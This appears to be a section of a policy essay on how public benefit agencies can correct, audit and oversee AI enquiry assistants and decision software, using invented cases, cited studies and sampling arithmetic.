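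Correcting the source text requires more caution than correcting an individual answer because it affects everyone. An expert who hurriedly writes "gifts from relatives do not count as income" fixes the answer about the washing machine, but may cause the assistant to answer that a monthly allowance from a parent is also exempt. The expert should test the new wording with both questions before publishing it.

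A correction to one person's case can also fail to reach other agencies that use the same data. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the tax authority's decision on a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it for means-tested schemes. If an official corrects the income figure but the housing agency keeps the old one, the person still gets the wrong housing benefit even though she won her case. The official's screen should list every agency that received the figure, and the correction should go to all of them.

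### Preserving the original output

An official who types over an answer may help the claimant and destroy her evidence in the same moment. The woman may later need to prove that the assistant told her to return the 400 euros. The monitoring experts also need the wrong text in order to find its cause. Instead of replacing the output, the system should add the correction as a new entry and leave the old one as it was. The record should contain:

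- the question or application data, the output word for word, and the time at which the person received it;
- the version of the software and of the reference text;
- the corrected output, with the official's name, the time and the reason;
- the date from which the correction applies, and the date on which the agency told the person.

The claimant should see the current answer first, with the earlier one marked as withdrawn. No reviewer, including the one who made the change, should be able to delete either answer. If an official edits a draft before sending it, the agency can keep the original internally, since the claimant never relied on it.

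Oswald notes that if a system keeps learning, the original decision may be difficult or impossible to recreate, which could obstruct the affected person's right to be heard. Oswald also wants the explanation of a decision to show whether the official disagreed with the algorithm and, if so, why the official followed it anyway.

The record needs separate dates for when an official made the correction and when it takes effect. If the agency wrongly stopped a benefit on 1 March and an official discovers this on 10 June, the correction should apply from 1 March, but the record should not suggest that the agency had been paying correctly since then. Zouridis and colleagues found that backdating was sometimes difficult in the Dutch systems. Staff could not delete a retracted decision that the computer had stored as a short code, and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

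Such a note preserves the history, but another agency's computer may read only the code. The retracted entry therefore also needs a "withdrawn" status that other systems recognise, so they stop using it.

ACUS recommends that agencies let users of guidance tools obtain a written record of their exchange, stamped with the date and time. If an agency thinks it may depart from the tool's answer, for instance when it imposes a penalty, it should say so prominently, including in that record. ACUS also asks agencies to consider whether relying on an answer in good faith should be a defence against a penalty. The recommendations do not cover decisions on benefits or permits.

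Old exchanges contain personal data, so an agency cannot keep everything forever. A sensible minimum is to keep each exchange for as long as the person could still object, appeal or face a penalty because of the answer. After that, experts can keep the wrong answer and its correction without the person's name.

### Opening hours

In the first of three invented cases, an assistant tells people that a benefits office is open until five on Fridays, but it actually closes at noon. Any agent who takes a call may immediately give the caller the correct closing time. The duty agent at the office may also change the hours in the shared list that feeds the assistant, the website and the recorded phone message. She needs no approval and only has to select "wrong hours" from a menu as the reason. The new time should appear within 15 minutes. The list keeps the old entry, and an expert reviews the changes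 weekly.

This is close to free editing, and it is safe because the duty agent knows the hours, no law needs interpreting, and a mistaken change is easy to reverse. She can change only her own office's hours, so a mistake cannot affect other branches.

A stricter arrangement would make sense if an error in the listed opening hours affected someone's rights. For example, a claimant might arrive at two o'clock on the last day for filing an objection and find the door locked. Correcting the list would not help her, so the duty agent should pass her case the same day to an official with the power to accept the objection as if it had arrived on time.

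### A general statement of an eligibility rule

An answer from the same assistant states that nobody with savings above 10,000 euros can receive housing benefit. That is true for most people, but in this invented scheme the limit does not apply to anyone over 67. A 70-year-old caller mentions the answer to an agent who knows about the exception.

The agent may tell him the correct rule at once, quoting the regulation, and attach the correction to his exchange. She may not rewrite the approved text, because her version would go to everyone and she might not know how the exception interacts with other rules. But she may withhold the answer by pressing a "hold" button. The assistant then tells people that staff are checking the rule and gives them a number to call.

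An expert then has two working hours to confirm the hold or lift it. If the answer is wrong, the expert drafts new wording and a lawyer approves it within two working days. The agency also searches the stored exchanges for people over 67 who received the old answer and invites them to apply. If the law allows, the agency should treat their applications as if they had arrived on the day they received the wrong answer.

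If 30 people an hour read the statement, 720 would read it during the three eight-hour days that the expert and the lawyer spent working on it. If the agent was mistaken and the answer was right, a two-hour hold would inconvenience 60 people. One agent's word is a good enough reason to stop the answer for two hours, because a wrongly discouraged pensioner may lose months of benefit, while most people affected by a needless hold would only have to make a phone call or wait a short time.

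If staff often put correct answers on hold, the agency could require two agents to agree before holding one. An agent who finds a spelling mistake only needs to flag it. If the law is unsettled, the agent should not choose an interpretation for the caller. ACUS recommends that agencies be open about the limits of a tool's advice when the law is unclear, so the expert should add a warning about those limits to the text.

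### Refusal of a benefit

In the last case, software proposes to refuse a man income support because 900 euros paid into his bank account last month put him over the limit. The money was a loan repayment from his brother. The software may grant claims by itself, but it must hold every proposed refusal for a caseworker, who has five working days to decide.

She asks the man about the deposit before she decides. If his explanation and documents satisfy her, she changes the entry from income to loan repayment, writes a one-line reason and reruns the calculation. She can grant the claim without a supervisor's approval. If the law also lets officials disregard income in cases of hardship, she may do that, with a fuller reason. If she refuses the claim, she has to respond to his explanation in the letter. If the law allows provisional payments, she may order one when she cannot finish in five days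 and he has nothing to live on.

A monitoring expert who later finds a wrong refusal in a sample may not change it himself, because he has not heard the applicant. He returns it to a caseworker, who must reopen the case within two working days. If he finds forty refusals involving repaid loans in a month, he has a question about such loans added to the application form. If the bank data turn out to be faulty, the head of the monitoring team may stop all proposed refusals within the hour and let grants continue, provided the fault cannot also produce wrong grants.

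This arrangement is expensive. If caseworkers spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 proposed refusals a week, the work would take about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. If the law permits automated refusals, an agency that cannot afford this could let the software refuse claims on grounds that leave nothing to explain, such as an applicant being 15 when the minimum age is 18. The applicant would still need a quick way to report a wrong date of birth.

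Requiring a supervisor's approval would be justified if the caseworker knows the applicant, if the arrears are unusually large, or if one office keeps granting claims that others refuse on the same facts. If samples showed that caseworkers made more results wrong than they corrected, the agency could let them change only facts they had checked with the applicant or in a document. It could not remove a decision that the law requires an official to make, so for hardship cases it would have to train the caseworkers or assign those cases to other officials.

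## Testing the arrangement before launch and in service

An agency that gives the right people the power to correct outputs may still not know whether they will catch errors. Green argues that governments have mostly assumed they will. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test how well its reviewers and its algorithm work together before launch.

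### The case against assuming that oversight works

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is close to first-level review. He reads the research as showing that people trust algorithms too much in some cases and override them too often in others. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override recommendations to release defendants, which has pushed up detention rates, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

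He also examines what regulators usually mean by meaningful oversight. Judges can already override algorithms, but this has not improved their decisions. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust wrong results more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He thinks part of the difficulty is that agencies adopt software because it does part of a task better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

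His second objection is that requiring oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. That discretion eased the court's worries about the score without making the score any better. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it may change a sentence, and it then has to be good enough to do so.

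Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify both the algorithm and the oversight in a written report. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests:

- if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone;
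- if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is good, software should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse;
- in the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. For cities, his model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

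### How well the argument has held up

Later experiments partly support Green. Wrong chatbot suggestions misled caseworkers in Los Angeles, much as he would have predicted. But caseworkers without a chatbot got about half the questions wrong, so letting people decide alone is not obviously a safe default. In Northampton County, supervisors who saw a risk score directed help better than those who didn't. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too broad. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and expects research to bring some improvement.

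Much of his evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, so it is a poor guide to how well staff would check an assistant's statements of the rules. His argument also does little to undermine second-level review, and his proposal relies on such review, since he wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after launch.

The claim that oversight makes weak systems look acceptable is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without oversight. The case of the Austrian employment service's algorithm is consistent with this claim. Green notes that the service praised the system's objectivity but, when critics objected, called it only a "second opinion". In 2025 a court cleared the algorithm because advisers had the authority to override it, but that authority doesn't show that they caught its mistakes.

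Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, responds to Green. He used 52 documents to reconstruct the history of six American welfare systems, and asked what pushed each one towards helping people or policing them. He accepts that oversight is largely nominal when a person reviews a finished output, but thinks it can work at what he calls the input stage, where a person makes the decision with the system's support. His example is Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, where there are published figures on how often staff depart from the score.

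This reply is weaker than it looks. American judges also work at the input stage, since they see a risk score and then decide for themselves, and Green found their overrides harmful. The stage at which a person steps in therefore cannot explain why hotline staff did better. Dedyaev also studied whether oversight stops a system from drifting towards control, not whether reviewers catch errors, and he coded all six cases alone.

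Green's demand for proof that reviewers catch errors is the only part of the argument that still holds. Some reviewers catch errors and others don't, and an agency can't tell from its manual which kind it has.

### A proposal for public benefits

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) proposes a broader kind of oversight for AI in American benefit programmes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote it for two advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, after a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and benefit recipients. Like Green, they first ask whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. They cite him for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although his article argues nearly the opposite. A later chapter describes the limits of human oversight more accurately.

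They want agencies to oversee both individual decisions and the system as a whole. If software keeps underestimating how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, someone with more authority than frontline staff should fix it, so that staff don't have to correct one case after another. The agency should also record how far staff may depart from an output, for instance whether they can set a new level of care or only adjust the proposed one within a margin.

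The two proposals differ most in whom they rely on. Green relies on experiments and then on a vote or public comment. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people who receive benefits to take part from the first discussion of a problem until the agency retires the system. They say the agency should pay these participants without counting the payment against their benefits. If recipients can't approve or reject a system, they should at least be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Green suggests public comment for state and federal agencies, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that comment on a regulation comes only after an agency has settled its plans, and that 30 days may be too short to examine a system that took years to build.

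Their proposal puts less weight on proof before launch. They admit that existing research does not show which methods of oversight suit benefits work, or what training reviewers need, and they ask agencies to monitor whatever they choose. This means the first claimants are harmed if the chosen method fails. An agency could reasonably combine the two approaches by involving claimants early and still making the launch depend on a trial.

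### A trial with the staff who will do the work

Green would begin with laypeople, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then move on to practitioners. Tests with laypeople can show whether a screen is confusing, but not whether staff will spot a misstated benefit rule, since most laypeople don't know the rule. An agency that wants to test an enquiry assistant should therefore go to its own staff fairly soon.

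Suppose the benefits agency recruits 60 service agents and gives each of them 30 test enquiries. Twenty agents work without the assistant. Another 20 see its answers, and the last 20 see its answers next to the relevant text of the regulation. In the two groups that use the assistant, six of the 30 answers are wrong, so each group meets 120 wrong answers. If the second group catches 60 of them and the third catches 84, the regulation text has probably raised detection from 50 to 70 per cent. (The estimate is rough, because the 120 results come from only 20 people.)

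The test also needs a group of agents who work without the assistant. If they give callers the right answer as often as the agents who use it, the assistant has not made the answers more accurate, although it may still save time. The agency should count the correct answers that agents reject, and record whether each correction reached the caller, because an agent may notice an error but be unable to find the right button to correct it.

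The trial should use the real screens, the usual time limits and the usual override form. Even then, agents may read more carefully in the trial, where one answer in five is wrong, than in ordinary work, where one in 17 is, so they are likely to detect a larger share of errors in the trial.

The agency should set the pass mark before testing. It might require agents to catch at least 80 per cent of wrong answers about eligibility and to reject no more than 2 per cent of correct ones. If they fall short, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Green advises improving an algorithm that needs many overrides, or else abandoning it.

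### Planted errors

Reviewers who did well in a trial may be less attentive a year later. The agency can check by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

Errors planted to test reviewers must not reach real claimants. If reviewers approve drafts before release, the software can block a planted draft even if a reviewer approves it. In a live service, a tester can phone as a fictitious claimant and quote a wrong answer. The agency can test experts who read samples by adding a few altered exchanges to the batch.

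Each agent sees few planted errors, so the results are a better measure of a team than of a person. If an agent catches 15 of 25 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39 and 79 per cent. Ranking staff on such figures would be unfair, and staff who fear the ranking may start rejecting anything that looks unusual. The agency should tell staff that it runs these tests and use the results to improve screens, training and workloads. It should also plant some correct answers that look odd, to find out how many of them reviewers reject.

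Testing a check with planted errors shows only whether it catches the kinds of error that were planted. Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, describes a software check on the enquiry assistant of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. The check compares every fee in a generated answer with the fees in the official record that the assistant retrieved. It caught all 40 wrong figures planted in the test and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers. But when two analysts read a separate sample of 40 real answers, they found two that described a neighbouring procedure instead of the one the person needed. The check cannot detect this kind of error because it compares fees only with the retrieved record, even when that is the wrong record.

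### Timed escalation

Detecting an error does little good if the case then sits in someone's inbox, so the agency tests how quickly staff correct it. A tester rings at four o'clock on a Friday, asks about the aunt's 400 euros and quotes the assistant's wrong answer. The agency records when the agent recognised the problem, when the case reached someone who could change the answer, when the tester heard the correct rule, and when the assistant began giving that rule to other people.

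Averages can hide failures. If eight out of ten test cases take an hour and two take ten days, the median is one hour and the mean is just over two days. The agency should investigate the two slow cases. Perhaps the only expert on gifts was on leave, or the agent sent the case to a mailbox that nobody reads. The agency should also compare the times with when harm would occur. Two days is fast enough for a letter that goes out next week but too slow for a payment that stops tomorrow.

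The test also shows what happens when nobody answers in time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't review outputs promptly. This costs money because some of those claims will be wrong. Dedyaev's work offers some support for the presumption. He concludes that the most important feature of a welfare system is who bears the consequences of its errors. Los Angeles County uses predictions to offer people help before they become homeless, so a wrong prediction may give someone help she didn't need. Over four years, that system did not drift towards control on any of Dedyaev's six measures. This is one case, and the system also had other safeguards.

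### An exercise in stopping the system

An agency that says it can suspend its assistant should test this on an ordinary working day, perhaps starting with a single topic. The official with the authority to suspend it gives the order, and colleagues time how long the assistant keeps answering. They also look for outputs already on their way, such as letters at the printer or results another agency has collected.

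Stored answers are easy to overlook. Tlaxcala's assistant reused earlier answers for 48 of 380 requests, according to Cruz Degante. Its software ties each stored answer to a version of the official record, and each answer expires after 14 days. Without such a safeguard, an assistant could keep repeating a wrong paragraph after an expert had corrected it.

The exercise should include the manual work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to switch efficiently to a fully manual process if a system fails. An agency that has cut its enquiry team since the launch may be able to turn the system off but have hardly anyone to take the calls. Staff should also practise restarting the system, because someone has to confirm that the fault has gone and deal with the cases that arrived in the meantime.

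In Michigan, nobody inside the responsible agency stopped MiDAS, a faulty system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud that wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Dedyaev found that the automatic accusations were switched on by one administrative decision, but undoing them took nine years and involved lawsuits, new legislation, a state Supreme Court ruling and a 20-million-dollar settlement. A stop exercise would have established who could order the system stopped, although it would not have made that person willing to act.

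### Random samples of released answers

Once the assistant is in service, monitoring experts need to read answers that nobody has questioned. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 6,000 are wrong. Frontline staff see 20,000 answers, including 3,000 of the wrong ones, and notice half of those errors. The experts then read a random sample of 1,000 released answers and recognise 80 per cent of the errors in it.

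| | Staff can correct answers before release | Staff can only flag answers after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the assistant produces | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers staff notice | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong answers that go out | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers in the experts' sample | about 45 | about 60 |
| Wrong answers the experts recognise | about 36 | about 48 |

Staff are equally attentive in both columns. The power to correct answers keeps 1,500 people from receiving a wrong one. Frontline staff never see half of the wrong answers, so training them better would not help the people who receive those answers.

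The 36 errors the experts found are less than 1 per cent of the 4,500 wrong answers that went out. Even if the experts phoned everyone who received one of those 36, about 4,460 people would keep their wrong answers. Reading all 100,000 answers at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours a month, and the experts would still miss 900 errors.

Sampling is much better at finding causes. Suppose one wrong paragraph in the reference text spoils 0.2 per cent of the answers, or 200 a month. If the experts have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the fault when they see it, they have a 0.16 per cent chance of finding it in any one sampled answer. Across all 1,000 answers in the sample, they have about an 80 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9984^1,000). One catch is enough for an expert to correct the paragraph, which spares 200 people a month from then on. It helps people who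 have already had the wrong answer only if the agency searches its records for them.

The experts are likely to miss a rarer fault. If it affects 0.02 per cent of answers, or 20 people a month, they have only about a 15 per cent chance of catching it in any one month. Over a year the chance rises to about 85 per cent, but by then 240 people have received the wrong answer. The experts can do better if they know which topic to check. If all 20 wrong answers concern gifts, and people ask 2,000 questions about gifts each month, reading 200 of those answers would give the experts about an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault, with a fifth of the reading. They still need the general sample to find faults in topics that nobody suspects.

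The experts' own mistakes also affect the agency's estimate of its error rate. If they miss a fifth of the errors and report 36 in 1,000 answers, the agency may conclude that 3.6 per cent of its answers are wrong, when the true figure is 4.5. The agency can plant known errors to measure the share that the experts miss, and then adjust its estimate.

People are easily too reassured by small samples. In Tlaxcala, a language model wrote 40 of the 380 answers given over eight weeks in 2026, and the rest came from fixed templates and other controlled routes. Two analysts who had not helped to build the assistant independently checked all 40 answers against the state's official gazette. They found no invented figures and judged 37 answers fully faithful. The other three left out a minor detail that did not affect costs or requirements.

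Yet Cruz Degante calculates that this result is compatible with a true rate of invented figures as high as 8.81 per cent. At that rate, 40 answers in a row would still contain no invented figures about one time in 40. The usual one-sided calculation, which uses a chance of one in 20, gives a limit of 7.22 per cent. In a service that generates 100,000 answers a month, a rate of 8.81 per cent would mean 8,810 answers with invented figures. The analysts would have needed about 300 answers, all without invented figures, to bring the one-sided limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

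The analysts read every generated answer from those weeks and found no errors, though they may have missed some they couldn't recognise. The result may not hold for the next eight weeks. Cruz Degante designed the system and the analysts work for the state, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

His audits also covered people who received no answer. The assistant rejected 48 requests as outside the state's responsibilities, four of them wrongly because they were worded very colloquially. When the assistant asked people to choose from a menu, 16 of 30 left without replying. A sample limited to completed answers would have missed both groups.

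### Complaints and appeals

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend using appeals and customer service calls to learn about the system. For each justified complaint, the agency should find out whether a reviewer saw the output beforehand, what was on her screen and whether she noticed anything wrong.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 80 of them win. The 40 per cent success rate can't be applied to all the refusals, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, and the count of 80 leaves out any wrong refusals that nobody appealed. If experts check a random 200 of the 4,800 refusals that nobody appealed, contact those people and find ten mistakes, the agency can expect about 240 wrong refusals in that group, three times as many as the appeals uncovered.

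A failed appeal does not prove that the output was right, either. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that claimants often have no lawyer and can't find out how the system works, and that hearing officers often defer to it. The number of appeals can also fall even when decisions have not improved. In New York's unemployment system, Dedyaev found that the formal right to appeal did not change, but live agents became hard to reach. An agency that sees fewer appeals should test whether callers can reach a live agent before concluding that its decisions have improved.

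New York's labour department also said that its system had prevented more than 36 billion dollars of fraud. According to Dedyaev, the department could not document this figure for the state comptroller's auditors and refused to give them the data they needed. If an agency counts every stopped payment as prevented fraud, each wrong refusal that nobody appeals makes its results look better.

### What an override rate can mean

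The override rate is easy to collect because the system records each change. But very different situations can produce the same rate, so it is easy to misread. In the invented example, frontline staff who can correct answers change 1,500 of the 20,000 they see, a rate of 7.5 per cent.

| Situation | Wrong answers among 20,000 | Wrong answers changed | Correct answers changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
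| Staff miss half of many errors | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Staff catch all of fewer errors | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Staff miss half the errors and spoil correct answers | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If staff change 200 of 20,000 answers, or 1 per cent, the assistant may have made only 200 mistakes, all caught by careful reviewers. Or it may have made 2,000, of which inattentive reviewers caught 200 and missed 1,800.

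Dedyaev nevertheless uses the frequency of rejections to decide whether oversight in a welfare system is real or nominal. An outside researcher has few alternatives, and Allegheny County was the only one of his six cases where published override figures confirmed that oversight was working. If reviewers reject almost nothing for many years in a system with known faults, there is good reason to suspect that oversight is nominal. But by this measure, a careful reviewer of an excellent system can also count as nominal oversight, and someone who rejects outputs at random can count as a real safeguard.

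Green notes that European and British guidance treats near-constant agreement between staff and software as a sign that the software is effectively making the decisions. If managers respond by expecting a certain number of overrides, staff can meet the target by changing correct outputs. Green still wants agencies to track overrides, partly to see whether staff treat racial groups differently.

Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate when the rate suddenly drops. For example, the rate might fall from 7.5 to 3 per cent in the month when the agency installs a new version of the assistant and raises each agent's daily target from 40 cases to 60. The new version may have reduced the share of answers that are wrong from 15 to 6 per cent, with staff still catching half of them. Or the share may still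 be 15 per cent, with staff now catching only one wrong answer in five. The agency can find out which by planting errors. If staff caught 50 out of 100 planted errors before the change and catch 20 out of 100 now, the agency should lower the target.
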